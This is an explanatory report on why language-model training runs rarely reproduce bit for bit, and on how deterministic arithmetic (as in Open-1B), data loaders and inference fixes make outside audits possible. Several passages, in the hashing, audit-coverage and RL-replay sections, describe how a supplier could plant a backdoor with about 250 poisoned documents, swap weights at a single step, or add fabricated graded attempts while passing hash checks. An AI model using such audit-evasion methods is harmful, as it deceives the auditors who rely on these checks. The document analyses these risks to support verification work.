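An experiment in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) isolates this effect in reinforcement learning. The researchers kept the seed and the total batch fixed and changed only how the program split each batch into smaller pieces before adding up the gradients. The gradient would have been the same with exact arithmetic, but the difference in rounding was enough to change the course of training. Repeating the same split reproduced the result bit for bit in all five runs.

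### Other sources of variation

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains several other differences between chips that can change the result. One is the fused multiply-add, an instruction that computes a × b + c and rounds once at the end. Separate instructions round the product first and then the sum. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 comes to 0 in separate steps, because the product 1.0201 rounds to 1.02. A fused calculation gives 0.0001. Compilers choose between the two methods and may choose differently for different chips.

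Chips also differ in how they handle numbers very close to zero (smaller than about 10⁻³⁸ in the 32-bit format), which are slow to compute with. Apple GPUs replace them with zero, while NVIDIA GPUs and ordinary processors keep them by default.

Random number generators can cause much larger differences. Donaghy and colleagues note that each platform has its own generator, so the same seed gives different numbers on an Apple GPU, an NVIDIA GPU and a CPU. Even on one NVIDIA GPU, the numbers a part of the model receives can depend on how the program divides the work. Two runs with the same seed could therefore start from entirely different weights.

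Software can change the arithmetic even when the training code stays the same. Libraries often include several routines for one operation, and some libraries time the routines on the machine and pick the fastest. Small variations in timing can change which routine is picked and therefore the order in which numbers are added. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, warns that new versions of its GPU software or the training framework can also change the numbers. A driver update can have the same effect if the driver compiles the final instructions for the chip.

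Changing the number of GPUs regroups the sums and can also change which examples are in each batch. Donaghy and colleagues point out that conventional data-loading programs produce a different order of examples when the number of workers changes. The different order disturbs training far more than rounding does. The number of GPUs can change partway through a run if a machine fails and the developer continues with fewer.

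Finally, a faulty chip may return a wrong answer without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a pretraining job on about 32,000 GPUs in which numerical faults and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total. Engineers traced them to seven machines, and finding a cause took several hours to several days.

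Those were only the errors someone noticed. ByteDance's *SDCs in the Wild* reports that standard tests miss over 60% of defective devices, partly because the errors appear only with particular data. Even a launch record that lists the chips, software versions and number of GPUs will omit errors that nobody detected.

### How a last-bit difference grows

Because each step builds on the last, a rounding difference carries over into the next gradient. Suppose two runs differ by a small amount d in one weight. Their gradients then differ by about h · d, where h is the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes). After one update with learning rate η, the difference becomes

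d(t+1) ≈ (1 − η · h) · d(t)

The difference shrinks where the loss curves gently upward (h is positive) and grows where it curves downward (h is negative). For example, if η = 0.1 and h = −1, the difference grows by 10% a step and is almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. It also grows where the loss curves upward so steeply that η · h is more than 2, because each update overshoots.

A real network has too many interacting weights for one number to describe it, but small differences can grow just as fast. In Chang and colleagues' short runs, the difference between two sets of weights grew from 0.00025% of the weights' overall size after step 1 to about 2% after step 100. The logged loss, shown to only four digits, first differed somewhere between steps 7 and 26.

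*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) studied this growth without any random variation. The researchers made training deterministic, copied a small image-recognition network, changed the weights slightly in one copy and trained both copies on the same batches. Changing a single weight at the start was enough to produce different networks. Matching up their neurons did not bring them closer, which suggests that the networks had not just learned the same thing in a different arrangement. The same change had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

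Pretrained networks were also far more stable than new ones, so two fine-tuning runs may stay closer together than two pretraining runs. But more pretraining made some language models less stable during fine-tuning.

Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between weights did not grow exponentially, but *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) found a clear exponential phase in small networks, followed by a plateau. The growth pattern doesn't affect a hash comparison, because any difference in the weights, however small, changes the hash.

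Hardware errors can also make identical training runs diverge. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) paired 15 faulty machines with healthy ones and trained the same model on both machines in each pair. They used a compiler that made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference came from a hardware error. In pretraining, the weights drifted apart while the loss stayed nearly identical. One faulty machine made no visible error until step 450, after which its model's weights quickly diverged too.

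Most of the models drifted at similar rates, even though some machines miscalculated far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that the errors mainly trigger the drift and the shape of the loss largely determines its speed. If so, occasional undetected errors could move the weights about as far as frequent ones.

### How far apart repeated runs end

Chang and colleagues also repeated a full pretraining run of 69,369 steps, using the original seed and starting weights. They measured the distance between two models as the size of the difference between their weights, divided by the size of one model's weights. If both sets of weights have the same overall size, this is

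relative distance = √(2 − 2c)

where c, the cosine similarity, is 1 for weights that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. Unrelated models are therefore about 1.41 apart. Two released models with different seeds were 1.42 apart, and the rerun was 1.34 from the original, with a cosine of only 0.110. By this measure, repeating the seed left only a faint resemblance. The rerun used different hardware from the original, but a second rerun on the same type of hardware as the first still ended 1.32 away from it.

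The difference in loss was much smaller. After step 10,000, the reruns' loss on text outside the training data stayed within 0.011 of the released models' average. The released models' own losses differed from that average by up to 0.0083.

A language model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the piece of text that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A model whose loss is 0.02 nats lower than another's typically gave the correct piece about 1.02 times the probability (e^0.02), for example 25.5% instead of 25%.

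*Error Diffusion Replaces Latent Weights* (Bonin, 2026), a study of small models with mostly one-bit weights, reports gaps in loss of up to about 0.02 nats between stable reruns of one configuration. Each run used a single GPU, so this variation can occur without a cluster. Bonin also continued training twelve times from a saved state, with identical weights, optimizer state and random numbers, and the best losses still varied by 0.016 to 0.018 nats.

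Other studies give smaller figures. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) repeated eight language-model runs with the same nominal seed and found losses within 0.0029 of the originals. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of about 0.008 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, and nearly as much when only one of them did. The models and measures differ, so these figures do not provide a general tolerance for differences between runs.

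Chang and colleagues found it hard to choose a tolerance in advance. Before their large reruns, they checked their setup by retraining a released model with 150 million weights. They required the retrained model's perplexity (e raised to the loss) to stay within 1% of the original's on each of eleven test sets. But the largest gap was 4.7% during training and 2.0% at the end, the latter again about 0.02 nats. Another run with the same setup differed from the first by a similar amount, so they treated the gap as ordinary variation and went ahead.

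Rounding can occasionally matter much more. In Bonin's largest models, before a change to the training method, rounding could determine whether a run stalled early, and stalled runs finished 0.14 to 0.20 nats worse.

### Similar performance, unrelated hashes

Repeated runs usually perform almost equally well, which is enough for many scientific and commercial purposes, but the resulting models can still give different answers. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a reading-comprehension task using a healthy machine and one of the faulty machines. The two versions scored 90.8% and 90.5% respectively, but disagreed on about 5% of the questions. Fine-tuning on a healthy machine with the examples in a different order changed 6.7% of the answers.

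Two models' hashes are unrelated whether the models differ in one bit or in every weight, so comparing hashes cannot show that they are close. In Chang and colleagues' short runs, the hashes would have differed after the first step.

Suppose an auditor retrains the hospital's model from the supplier's records and gets a different hash. The records may be accurate, and the mismatch may come from rounding alone. Or the supplier may have left out 250 poisoned documents, which were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. That few documents would probably have little effect on the average loss, so the auditor could see a different hash and a similar loss in both cases. A mismatch is evidence of a different recipe only if the developer has removed the other sources of variation, including changes in the order of addition.

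## Training that can be replayed bit for bit

The main training frameworks have a deterministic mode, a group of settings that removes most of this variation if the machine and software stay the same. Getting identical weights on different hardware requires specially written arithmetic. In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model it pretrained with such arithmetic so that outsiders could repeat any step and compare hashes.

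### Deterministic modes

A deterministic mode replaces or switches off routines whose results can vary. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) describes a command that makes the framework use a deterministic routine wherever it has one and stop with an error where it has none. Developers can choose a warning instead of an error, but the fast attention routines then print the warning once and keep using a backward pass whose results can vary. A training record should therefore state whether the mode was set to stop or only to warn. Developers also need to set seeds separately for PyTorch, Python and the mathematics library NumPy, because each has its own random number generator.

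AMD's Primus software changes several settings at once, and AMD lists what each one gives up.

| Source of variation | What Primus does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions in matrix products | Forbids them | Slower matrix products |
| Timing tests that pick the fastest routine | Turns them off | The routine may not be the fastest |
| Routines compiled during the run | Turns off PyTorch's compiler | No speed gain from compiling |
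| The order in which GPUs add their gradients | Always passes data around a ring | No use of faster patterns that suit the cluster |

NVIDIA's Megatron training software needs similar changes. According to NVIDIA's *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism_utils*, one function sets the model's options and stops GPUs from exchanging certain data while they compute, because those exchanges can vary. Exact repetition also depends on three settings outside the model's configuration. NVIDIA's launcher sets them, but a developer who starts the job another way has to set them by hand.

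Some models also have their own GPU routines, which the general settings do not affect. AMD's engineers tested an eight-layer version of DeepSeek-V4, a Chinese open model, and found two such routines that made the backward pass vary between runs. The configuration they confirmed as repeatable turns off all the model's special routines and uses a plain form of attention, which needs so much memory that only short texts fit. AMD calls it "a correctness harness, not a training recipe". The engineers tested repeatability by comparing the logged losses of two runs, which is a weaker test than comparing hashes. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the logged losses still agreed for several steps after the weights had diverged.

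How much deterministic mode slows training depends on the model and the settings. For reinforcement learning, *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training*, a guide from the open-source training library verl, gives a typical slowdown of 10–30%. AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation but not for production runs.

A deterministic mode guarantees identical results only while the setup stays the same, because it fixes the order of additions for one setup, and another chip or software release may have a different fixed order. PyTorch does not guarantee identical results across releases, individual commits or platforms. According to AMD, the number of GPUs and the way the model is split among them generally have to stay the same too. Vendors may still call this property reproducibility. NVIDIA's *Deterministic Training and Reproducibility* defines reproducible training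 as identical results from the same seed, data and hardware.

An auditor could repeat the hospital supplier's fine-tuning in a deterministic mode, but would have to rent the same number and type of GPUs and start from the supplier's container image. This gets harder as those GPUs go out of use.

### Finding faults by comparing bits

Repeatable training also helps developers find faults. When a long run goes wrong, engineers often repeat part of it and compare the loss, but the loss reflects millions of operations, so a fault in one can go unnoticed. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares intermediate results instead. It takes a short fingerprint of the data passing between operations, matches the operations in two runs and finds the first point where the fingerprints differ.

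As with hashes of finished weights, a mismatch indicates a fault only after engineers have removed harmless variation. ByteDance uses OpGuard in pretraining and later training, and it has helped diagnose more than twenty production problems, including silent data corruption and timing faults in GPU kernels that existing checks had missed. Zhou and colleagues report that debugging time fell from days to minutes.

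Comparing bits is therefore practical inside a large company, which can run both jobs on the same chips and software. Outside auditors rarely can.

### How Open-1B fixes the arithmetic

Open-1B removes the need for matching hardware. It relies on RepOps, a Gensyn library of mathematical operations that return the same bits on CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The library also supports Gensyn's *Verde*, a system for checking machine-learning work done on untrusted computers.

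Other researchers had achieved exact repetition at a smaller scale. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports training models with up to 117 million weights and getting identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Microsoft's *RepDL* is another library for bitwise reproducible training.

RepOps adds numbers in one fixed order on every chip, even where another order would be faster, and never fuses a multiplication with an addition. It also replaces numbers very close to zero with zero on every chip, because Apple GPUs already do. Donaghy and colleagues treat this as a general rule that every machine has to behave like the least capable one to get the same result everywhere.

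Machines must also divide in the same way. An ordinary processor rounds the exact quotient, while NVIDIA's software multiplies by a rounded reciprocal, so the last bit can differ unless the divisor is a power of two. Gensyn's cluster had six nodes (servers with eight GPUs each), and instead of dividing by six to average over them, every machine multiplied by the same precomputed value of 1/6.

Random numbers come from a counter-based generator. An ordinary generator works from an internal state, but this one computes the number at position i directly:

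x(i) = F(seed, i)

The 500th starting weight therefore gets the same value on any chip, no matter how the program divides the work. Open-1B needs few other random numbers during training because its developers left out dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network.

Most of the model's matrix products use int8, a format for 8-bit whole numbers. Adding whole numbers involves no rounding, so the order of addition does not affect the total as long as the total fits in the available space. The developers chose int8 mainly for speed. The rest of the model still uses floating-point numbers and needs the fixed order.

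### The same data on any number of GPUs

The training data must also arrive in the same order, even if the number of GPUs changes. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) trained a language model with a billion weights on 16 GPUs, saved a checkpoint at step 150 and resumed from it on 8, 32 and 64 GPUs. With an ordinary data loader, each number of GPUs gave a different loss curve. With the Zephon data loader, the curves coincided and the hash of every batch matched the original run's.

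The engineers then trained the model from scratch on 20 billion tokens, using 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs in turn. With the ordinary loader, scores on one group of tests varied by up to 0.82 points. That is about four times the threshold the tests' creators used when comparing datasets, so a team could mistake the effect of extra GPUs for that of better data. Zephon reduced the spread to 0.05 points. The remaining variation may come from rounding, since Zephon fixes the batches but not the arithmetic.

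Open-1B's loader works on the same principle. It draws documents from four public collections in an order that depends only on the seed and the lists of files. It joins them into one stream of tokens and cuts the stream into numbered windows of 4,097 tokens, enough for the model to read 4,096 and predict the token after each. Only then does the loader assign windows to GPUs. With R GPUs, numbered from 0, window m goes to GPU number

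m mod R

which is the remainder after dividing m by R. Window 130 goes to GPU 34 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 10 in a cluster of 24, but it belongs to the same training step in both. The loader also saves its exact place in the stream, so a restarted run or an auditor can continue with the same windows.

### Adding gradients and recording each step

At the end of a step, the cluster has to combine the gradients from all 48 GPUs. The usual NVIDIA communication library chooses an order of addition that depends on the cluster, so the developers wrote their own routines. Within a node, the GPUs first exchange pieces of their gradients, which involves no arithmetic, and then add the pieces in order from the first GPU to the eighth. The six nodes combine their results in pairs:

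((n₁ + n₂) + (n₃ + n₄)) + (n₅ + n₆)

Each GPU then hashes its share of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, along with the data it used. Gensyn publishes the hashes for every step, a full checkpoint every 100 steps, the dataset and the training code. An auditor can use the hashes to check a replay between checkpoints, though training would be just as repeatable without them.

The developers also replaced a common manual decision with a written rule. If the overall size of the gradient exceeds 5, the program skips five updates. Two batches triggered the rule during the run, and an auditor can apply it at the same points.

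### Auditing one step on a single device

An auditor with one GPU can imitate the whole cluster by doing its work in sequence. For a step in the main phase of training, the audit goes as follows.

1. The auditor loads the weights, the optimizer's state and the position in the data stream from just before the step.
2. The device takes the part of the first GPU. It works through that GPU's six small batches, each with four windows, and adds up the gradients.
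3. It does the same for the other seven GPUs in the node, adding each result to a running total in order, and multiplies the total by 1/8.
4. It repeats this for the other five nodes and combines the six results in the same pairs as the cluster did.
5. It multiplies the sum by 1/6, updates the weights, hashes the new state and compares the hash with the published one.

The device processes 288 small batches in total, or 4,718,592 tokens. It keeps running totals and can move the idle ones to disk, so it never has to hold 48 gradients in memory at once. The auditor can use an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple computer or an ordinary processor, but must know the original cluster's layout to add numbers in the same order.

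The original cluster typically took 28 seconds for such a step. At the same speed per chip, one H100 (the GPU Gensyn used) would need about 22 minutes. An auditor who picks a step between two published checkpoints would first have to replay the steps leading up to it. Replaying a full stretch of 100 steps would take one H100 about 37 hours.

A match confirms that the published data and code turn the earlier state into the later one. A mismatch does not prove dishonesty, since an undetected chip error in the original run would also cause one. Both the cluster and the auditor use RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. A fault in the library could therefore affect both calculations in the same way and leave the hashes matching, just as a faulty compiler can affect both a software build and its rebuild.

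### What reproducibility cost

Gensyn trained Open-1B, which has 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. The run took 29.5 days on six nodes, of which 27.8 were active training. Donaghy and colleagues measured the slowdown by training the same model on the same data with ordinary PyTorch. The table gives speeds in tokens per second and, in brackets, how many times slower each version was than PyTorch on the same number of nodes. The abbreviation bf16 stands for bfloat16.

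| Version | One node | Six nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch, bf16 | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Reproducible, bf16 | 23,600 (12.2) | 129,100 (8.8) |
| Reproducible, int8 | 42,100 (6.8) | 217,500 (5.2) |
| Reproducible, int8, with a hash at every step | 40,000 (7.2) | 169,400 (6.7) |

The factor of 12.2 is the fairest measure of how much the reproducible arithmetic slows training, because both versions use the same number format. On one node, PyTorch used 40.5% of the chips' theoretical peak speed, and the reproducible version used 3.3%. The factor of 6.8 for int8 combines the slowdown from reproducibility with a speedup from smaller numbers.

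The drop in the slowdown from 6.8 to 5.2 times on six nodes may partly reflect their slow shared network, which held back ordinary PyTorch more than the reproducible version. The gap might stay wider on a better network. Donaghy and colleagues' summary figure of about five times also excludes hashing. With hashing, which the released run used, the factor was 6.7. At these speeds, ordinary PyTorch would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days. The developers expect to remove most of the hashing time, about six seconds a step, by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

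Open-1B also finished training with a loss about 0.2 nats worse than that of the PyTorch model trained in bf16 on the same data. The PyTorch model therefore typically assigned the correct next token about 1.22 times the probability (e^0.2), for example 30.5% instead of 25%. Ordinary repeated runs can differ by about 0.02 nats, roughly a tenth of this gap. The two models differed in both number format and software, but the int8 format is the likelier cause. A reproducible bf16 run might have avoided most of the gap, but it would have taken nearly twice as long to train on one node.

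The slow training also limited the amount of data. OLMo 2 1B, an earlier open model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens as Open-1B and averaged 31.9 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B.

Training with 8-bit numbers became unstable in early tests, and the need for reproducibility limited how the developers could fix it. The standard remedy is to round numbers up or down at random, but this would have required adding a counter-based random number generator to the optimizer. Instead, the developers recalculated the spacing of the 8-bit values from the current weights at every step, which added about 2% to the training time.

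### How much of the run an audit covers

Replaying all 80,957 steps would keep one H100 busy for more than three and a half years at the original speed, so most auditors can check only a sample. Suppose they check a random fraction f of the steps and the developer falsified k steps. Each false step escapes with probability 1 − f, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Share of steps checked | 1 false step | 10 false steps | 100 false steps |
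|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about 810 steps) | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |

For a single false step, the formula reduces to f, so auditors have to check 95% of the run for a 95% chance of catching it.

A dishonest developer could swap in altered weights at a single step and follow the published recipe from then on, and every other step would replay correctly. A large swap might show up as a jump between neighbouring checkpoints, but a small one might not. The developer could also add undisclosed text to one step, which holds about 3,500 documents of average length. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a backdoor, although they scattered them through the whole dataset.

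Donaghy and colleagues propose that many independent auditors check different steps until they have covered the run. This takes coordination, because auditors who picked steps at random would still miss about 37% of them after as many checks as there are steps. It would be more efficient to assign each auditor one of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints. Each auditor would need an H100 for about a day and a half, or somewhat longer for stretches in the final phase, which used larger batches. Users would then have to trust the auditors' reports or have several people check each stretch.

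Gensyn appears to have published no count of the steps that outsiders have checked. Donaghy and colleagues give none, and Gensyn's home page had no news of an audit in mid-November 2026. The developers repeated some steps themselves. Engineering problems forced them to restart from checkpoints, which split the run into seven segments. They compared hashes where the segments overlapped. These comparisons support the claim that the run could be repeated on the developers' own equipment, but they do not replace an outside audit on other hardware.

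### A fundamental limit or an engineering cost

Hatta calls exact reproduction of large models a "tractable engineering problem". According to Hatta, the US Software Engineering Institute similarly considers the irreproducibility of machine learning largely a myth, because developers can control the random seeds and suppress the parallel operations that cause variation.

Much of Hatta's evidence comes from running finished models. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical answers in 1,000 runs of a model with eight billion weights, but the model lost about 61.5% of its speed. Another team reduced the loss to about 34%. Running a model doesn't involve a backward pass or adding gradients between nodes, so these results are only indirect evidence about pretraining. Hatta also cites a 2022 study that exactly reproduced the training of seven deep-learning models.

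NIST's guidance, by Booth and colleagues, is more cautious, but it discusses the limits of tracking data and training rather than whether a run can be repeated exactly, so the two sides are partly answering different questions.

Open-1B is strong evidence for what Hatta and the Software Engineering Institute say about arithmetic. Its developers built a pretraining process that different kinds of chips can repeat exactly, for a model about 14 times the size of the largest one that Srivastava and colleagues tested. But suppressing parallel operations slows training substantially, because GPUs get much of their speed from them.

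Bit-for-bit replay would be much harder for the largest models. OpenAI reports more than 10 trillion training tokens for GPT-6 Astra, at least 25 times as many as for Open-1B. Communication would also take longer on a larger cluster. Gensyn's method sends the whole gradient between nodes in log₂ N rounds for N nodes, or two rounds for four nodes and ten for 1,024. In isolated tests on six nodes, this exchange took 3.5 times as long as the usual one, partly because six is not a power of two.

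Large models often split single layers across GPUs or use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Open-1B does neither. AMD's example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn deterministic mode off because it disables the fast routines they rely on. For the largest models, Hatta instead suggests letting third parties rebuild samples of the training run. These samples could also miss a single false step.

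Exact repetition also cannot show that the training data is harmless. Open-1B's developers took their text from public collections and relied mainly on the filtering already done on them. If an attacker had planted text in one of those collections, every replay would train on it and produce the expected hashes. A complete audit could rule out only training on data outside the published dataset. But if researchers later identified the planted text, they could find the exact step at which the model trained on it, because the seed and the file lists determine the order of the documents.

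## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and manual decisions

An auditor can replay a pretraining step because the training text exists before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text during the run, and a person or a program grades it. The final weights therefore also depend on graders, outside models and tools, any of which may have changed or disappeared by the time someone tries to repeat the run.

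### What enters the weights after pretraining

Developers usually fine-tune a language model in several stages. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) reran the official recipe for OLMo 2 1B in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. The model trains on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and finally through two rounds of reinforcement learning, one on maths and instruction-following prompts and the other on maths alone.

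Other recipes add a reward model, a separate model trained on people's choices to predict which answers they prefer. Each kind of input needs its own record.

| Input | What to keep | What may prevent a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers written by people | Prompts, answers and their order | A writer withdraws consent and the developer deletes the answers |
| Human preferences | Both answers, the choice and the raters' instructions | The same, and new raters may choose differently |
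| Reward model | Its weights, software and training data | The developer replaced it during the run and kept only the latest version |
| Text from other models | The text, prompts, sampling settings and exact model version | The provider has retired the model or changed it under the same name |
| The model's own graded attempts | Prompts, attempts, grades, grader code and tools | The grader, or a website it relied on, has changed |

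Repeating the training is easier than recreating its inputs. If the hospital's supplier used an outside model to write example summaries for training and kept them, it can train on them again after the provider retires that model, but nobody can regenerate them to check where they came from.

According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the OLMo 2 team chose learning rates for fine-tuning by testing many values on earlier development checkpoints. Those checkpoints influenced the released models, even though the released models don't descend from them. The 32-billion-weight model also switched to a reinforcement learning method that needed no reward model, so the training recipe differed within the OLMo 2 family.

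### From generated text to weights

Reinforcement learning repeats a short loop.

1. A generation engine loads the current weights and writes several attempts at each prompt.
2. A grader scores the attempts. It may be a reward model, a program that checks a maths answer, or a set of software tests.
3. The training program computes the probability of each attempt again and works out how to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
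4. It updates the weights and sends them to the generation engine for the next round.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, give the simplest form of the update, which in this notation is

w(t+1) = w(t) + η · average of [R(a) · ∇ log p(a)]

Here a is an attempt, R(a) is its grade, p(a) is the probability that the training program assigns to it, and ∇ gives the direction in which log p(a) increases fastest. The average is over the attempts that the engine generated.

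A rounding difference can therefore have a much larger immediate effect than in pretraining. Suppose four of eight attempts at a problem are correct and score 1, while the others score 0. GRPO, a common method, subtracts the average score for that prompt from each attempt's score. Before a further scaling step, the correct attempts therefore count as +0.5 and the wrong ones as −0.5.

Suppose rounding changes one token in a correct attempt, and the attempt then ends in a wrong answer. The average falls to 0.375, so the three remaining correct attempts count as +0.625 and the five wrong ones as −0.375. That one token changes how all eight attempts influence the weights, and the updated weights generate the next round of text.

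### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model normally picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it has computed. At a "temperature" of zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed why the text often varies anyway.

A user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches whose size varies with load, and its routines split long sums differently for small and large batches, which can change the result. Many engineers had attributed the variation to parallel GPU lanes finishing in a varying order. Thinking Machines pointed out that the forward pass usually contains no additions that depend on that order, so the same batch of requests gives the same bits every time.

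The researchers asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The remedy is to make each routine batch-invariant, so that it adds a request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The researchers used one configuration for all matrix products. For attention, they split each sum into pieces of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of pieces, so a sum over 1,000 positions always splits into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. All 1,000 texts were then identical.

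They timed a smaller model, with eight billion weights, answering 1,000 requests. It normally took 26 seconds, compared with 55 for the batch-invariant version, or 42 with a better attention routine. The increase from 26 to 42 seconds means speed fell by about 38%. Hatta reports a 61.5% loss of speed, but that figure is the increase in time.

The figure of about 34% that Hatta gives for another team is also an increase in time. It comes from LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which reports it for SGLang, a widely used inference engine. SGLang's developers also made random sampling repeatable at higher temperatures by computing random numbers from a seed for each request. The slowdown has continued to shrink, and *Detent* (2026) reports batch-invariant generation at close to normal speed.

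### Making generation and training agree

The generation engine and the training program are usually different software and split the work differently, so they can give the same token different probabilities even with identical weights. The training program then updates the model on text that is less likely under its own probabilities.

Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, measured this mismatch in a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights. At similar levels of uncertainty about the next token, the typical mismatch was 65–96% as large as the change from one training step. Altering a single internal number by one rounding unit changed the probabilities of later tokens by 69–91% of the typical mismatch. Making the two programs' calculations nearly identical therefore does little to reduce the mismatch.

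The mismatch can also make a training run fail. In an experiment by Thinking Machines, reward collapsed partway through unless the researchers corrected for the mismatch mathematically or removed it.

Batch-invariant routines do not remove it if the programs split layers across different numbers of GPUs, which engineers call tensor parallelism. Zhang and colleagues solved this in November 2025 with a fixed tree of additions. For eight partial results, the order is always

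((p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄)) + ((p₅ + p₆) + (p₇ + p₈))

One GPU can compute the whole tree, two can compute half each, and four can compute a pair each, all with the same result. On one maths test, Qwen3-8B produced twelve different texts per problem across twelve combinations of batch size and GPU count. Batch-invariant routines alone reduced the average number of different texts per problem to 7.87, and adding the tree reduced it to one.

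Unimatch, which Zhu and colleagues at Tencent and several universities published in November 2026, lets each program keep splitting the work in the way that suits it best. Where possible, each GPU computes complete results, so there are no partial results to add. Elsewhere, the software converts partial results to whole numbers before adding them, so the total is the same in any order.

| | Tree of additions | Unimatch |
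|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning test | Qwen3 with 1.7 billion weights, on four L40S GPUs | Qwen3 with 30 billion weights, on 64 H20 GPUs |
| Other models tested | Four with 7–32 billion weights (generation only) | One with 35 billion weights |
| Time | 22–63% longer for generation | 0.98–1.04 times normal for a whole training step |
| Remaining conditions | Both programs need the special routines; no support yet for quantized formats | GPUs must give the same bits for each instruction; 21–34% more peak memory for training; new operations need new routines |

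Unimatch's two programs computed the same probability for every one of the 16.6 billion tokens generated over 300 steps. The ordinary programs' probabilities differed on 88.2% of tokens, and their run collapsed. Its score on a maths test fell to 2.2%, while the Unimatch run reached 36.7%. Zhu and colleagues ran each version only once, though they note that another team also found ordinary generation unstable with this model and recipe.

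Rival methods are also improving. In November 2025, *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, from the project behind vLLM, another common inference engine, reported that exact agreement between training and inference made training 2.4 times slower for a 1.7-billion-weight model. By October 2026, vLLM (2026) had achieved agreement on the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Flash while keeping 91% of generation speed.

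### Agreement within a run and repetition between runs

None of this guarantees that a second run will give the same weights. Unimatch's guarantee covers the probabilities from the forward pass. Its attention gradients still depend on how the training program splits long texts, so two runs can each have perfect internal agreement and still end with different weights.

To repeat a whole run, developers also have to make the backward pass deterministic and fix the order of requests. LMSYS did so for Qwen3-8B, and two runs gave identical curves. In verl, the reward model must also grade one attempt at a time, because its part of the engine has no batch-invariant mode. Grading this way can slow training considerably more than the other deterministic settings do.

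verl cannot repeat runs in which the model works as an agent over several turns, searching a database or running code. The time each tool takes varies, which changes the order in which requests reach the engine. The tools may also be unavailable. yichuan-w, in *oss agentic rl reproduction*, tried to rerun several open recipes for training agents and could not start one of them because its training data and test environment were missing. Another recipe, for a search agent, worked well.

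Saving the generated text and repeating only the training takes less compute. If the training program is deterministic, the saved tokens, grades, probabilities and batch groupings are enough to recreate the weights. At four bytes for each token and four for its probability, the 16.6 billion tokens in the Unimatch run would take up about 133 gigabytes, slightly less than the weights of a 70-billion-weight model.

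The record has to contain the token IDs as well as the text, because different token sequences can represent the same text. LMSYS (2026) describes a system that saves the exact tokens and the full tree of an agent's work, including that of any helper agents it starts.

Such a replay does not verify that the model wrote the saved text. A dishonest supplier could add fabricated attempts with high grades, and the replay would still produce the expected hash. To catch this, a checker would have to regenerate at least a sample of the attempts, which again requires batch-invariant routines and working tools.

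### Restarts, skipped batches and changed settings

Engineers also intervene during training, often because of a loss spike (a sudden jump in the model's error). *COPUS* (2026) reports that Google's PaLM team saw about 20 spikes while training a model with 540 billion weights. Each time, they returned to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the batch that seemed to have caused it. The team behind OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

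An engineer may skip a batch that contains no bad data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports that skipping high-loss batches only delayed the spikes, which suggests that the weights and the optimizer's state caused them. A log should therefore record which batches an engineer skipped separately from why the engineer suspected them.

The 2025 training of Marin 32B, a model from the open lab Marin, is an unusually well-documented example. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) describes how the lab began the run on one generation of Google's AI chips and moved to an older one when the newer chips became scarce. Marin's own log lists the later events.

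At about step 56,400, the team lowered the limit on the size of the gradient from 1.0 to 0.2. Persistent spikes appeared around step 70,000. At step 72,233, the team added a limit on unusually large updates, and later switched it off between roughly steps 74,000 and 80,000. It also tried rebuilding the optimizer's state, which it called "necromancy", and using a different optimizer, but nothing it tried stopped the spikes.

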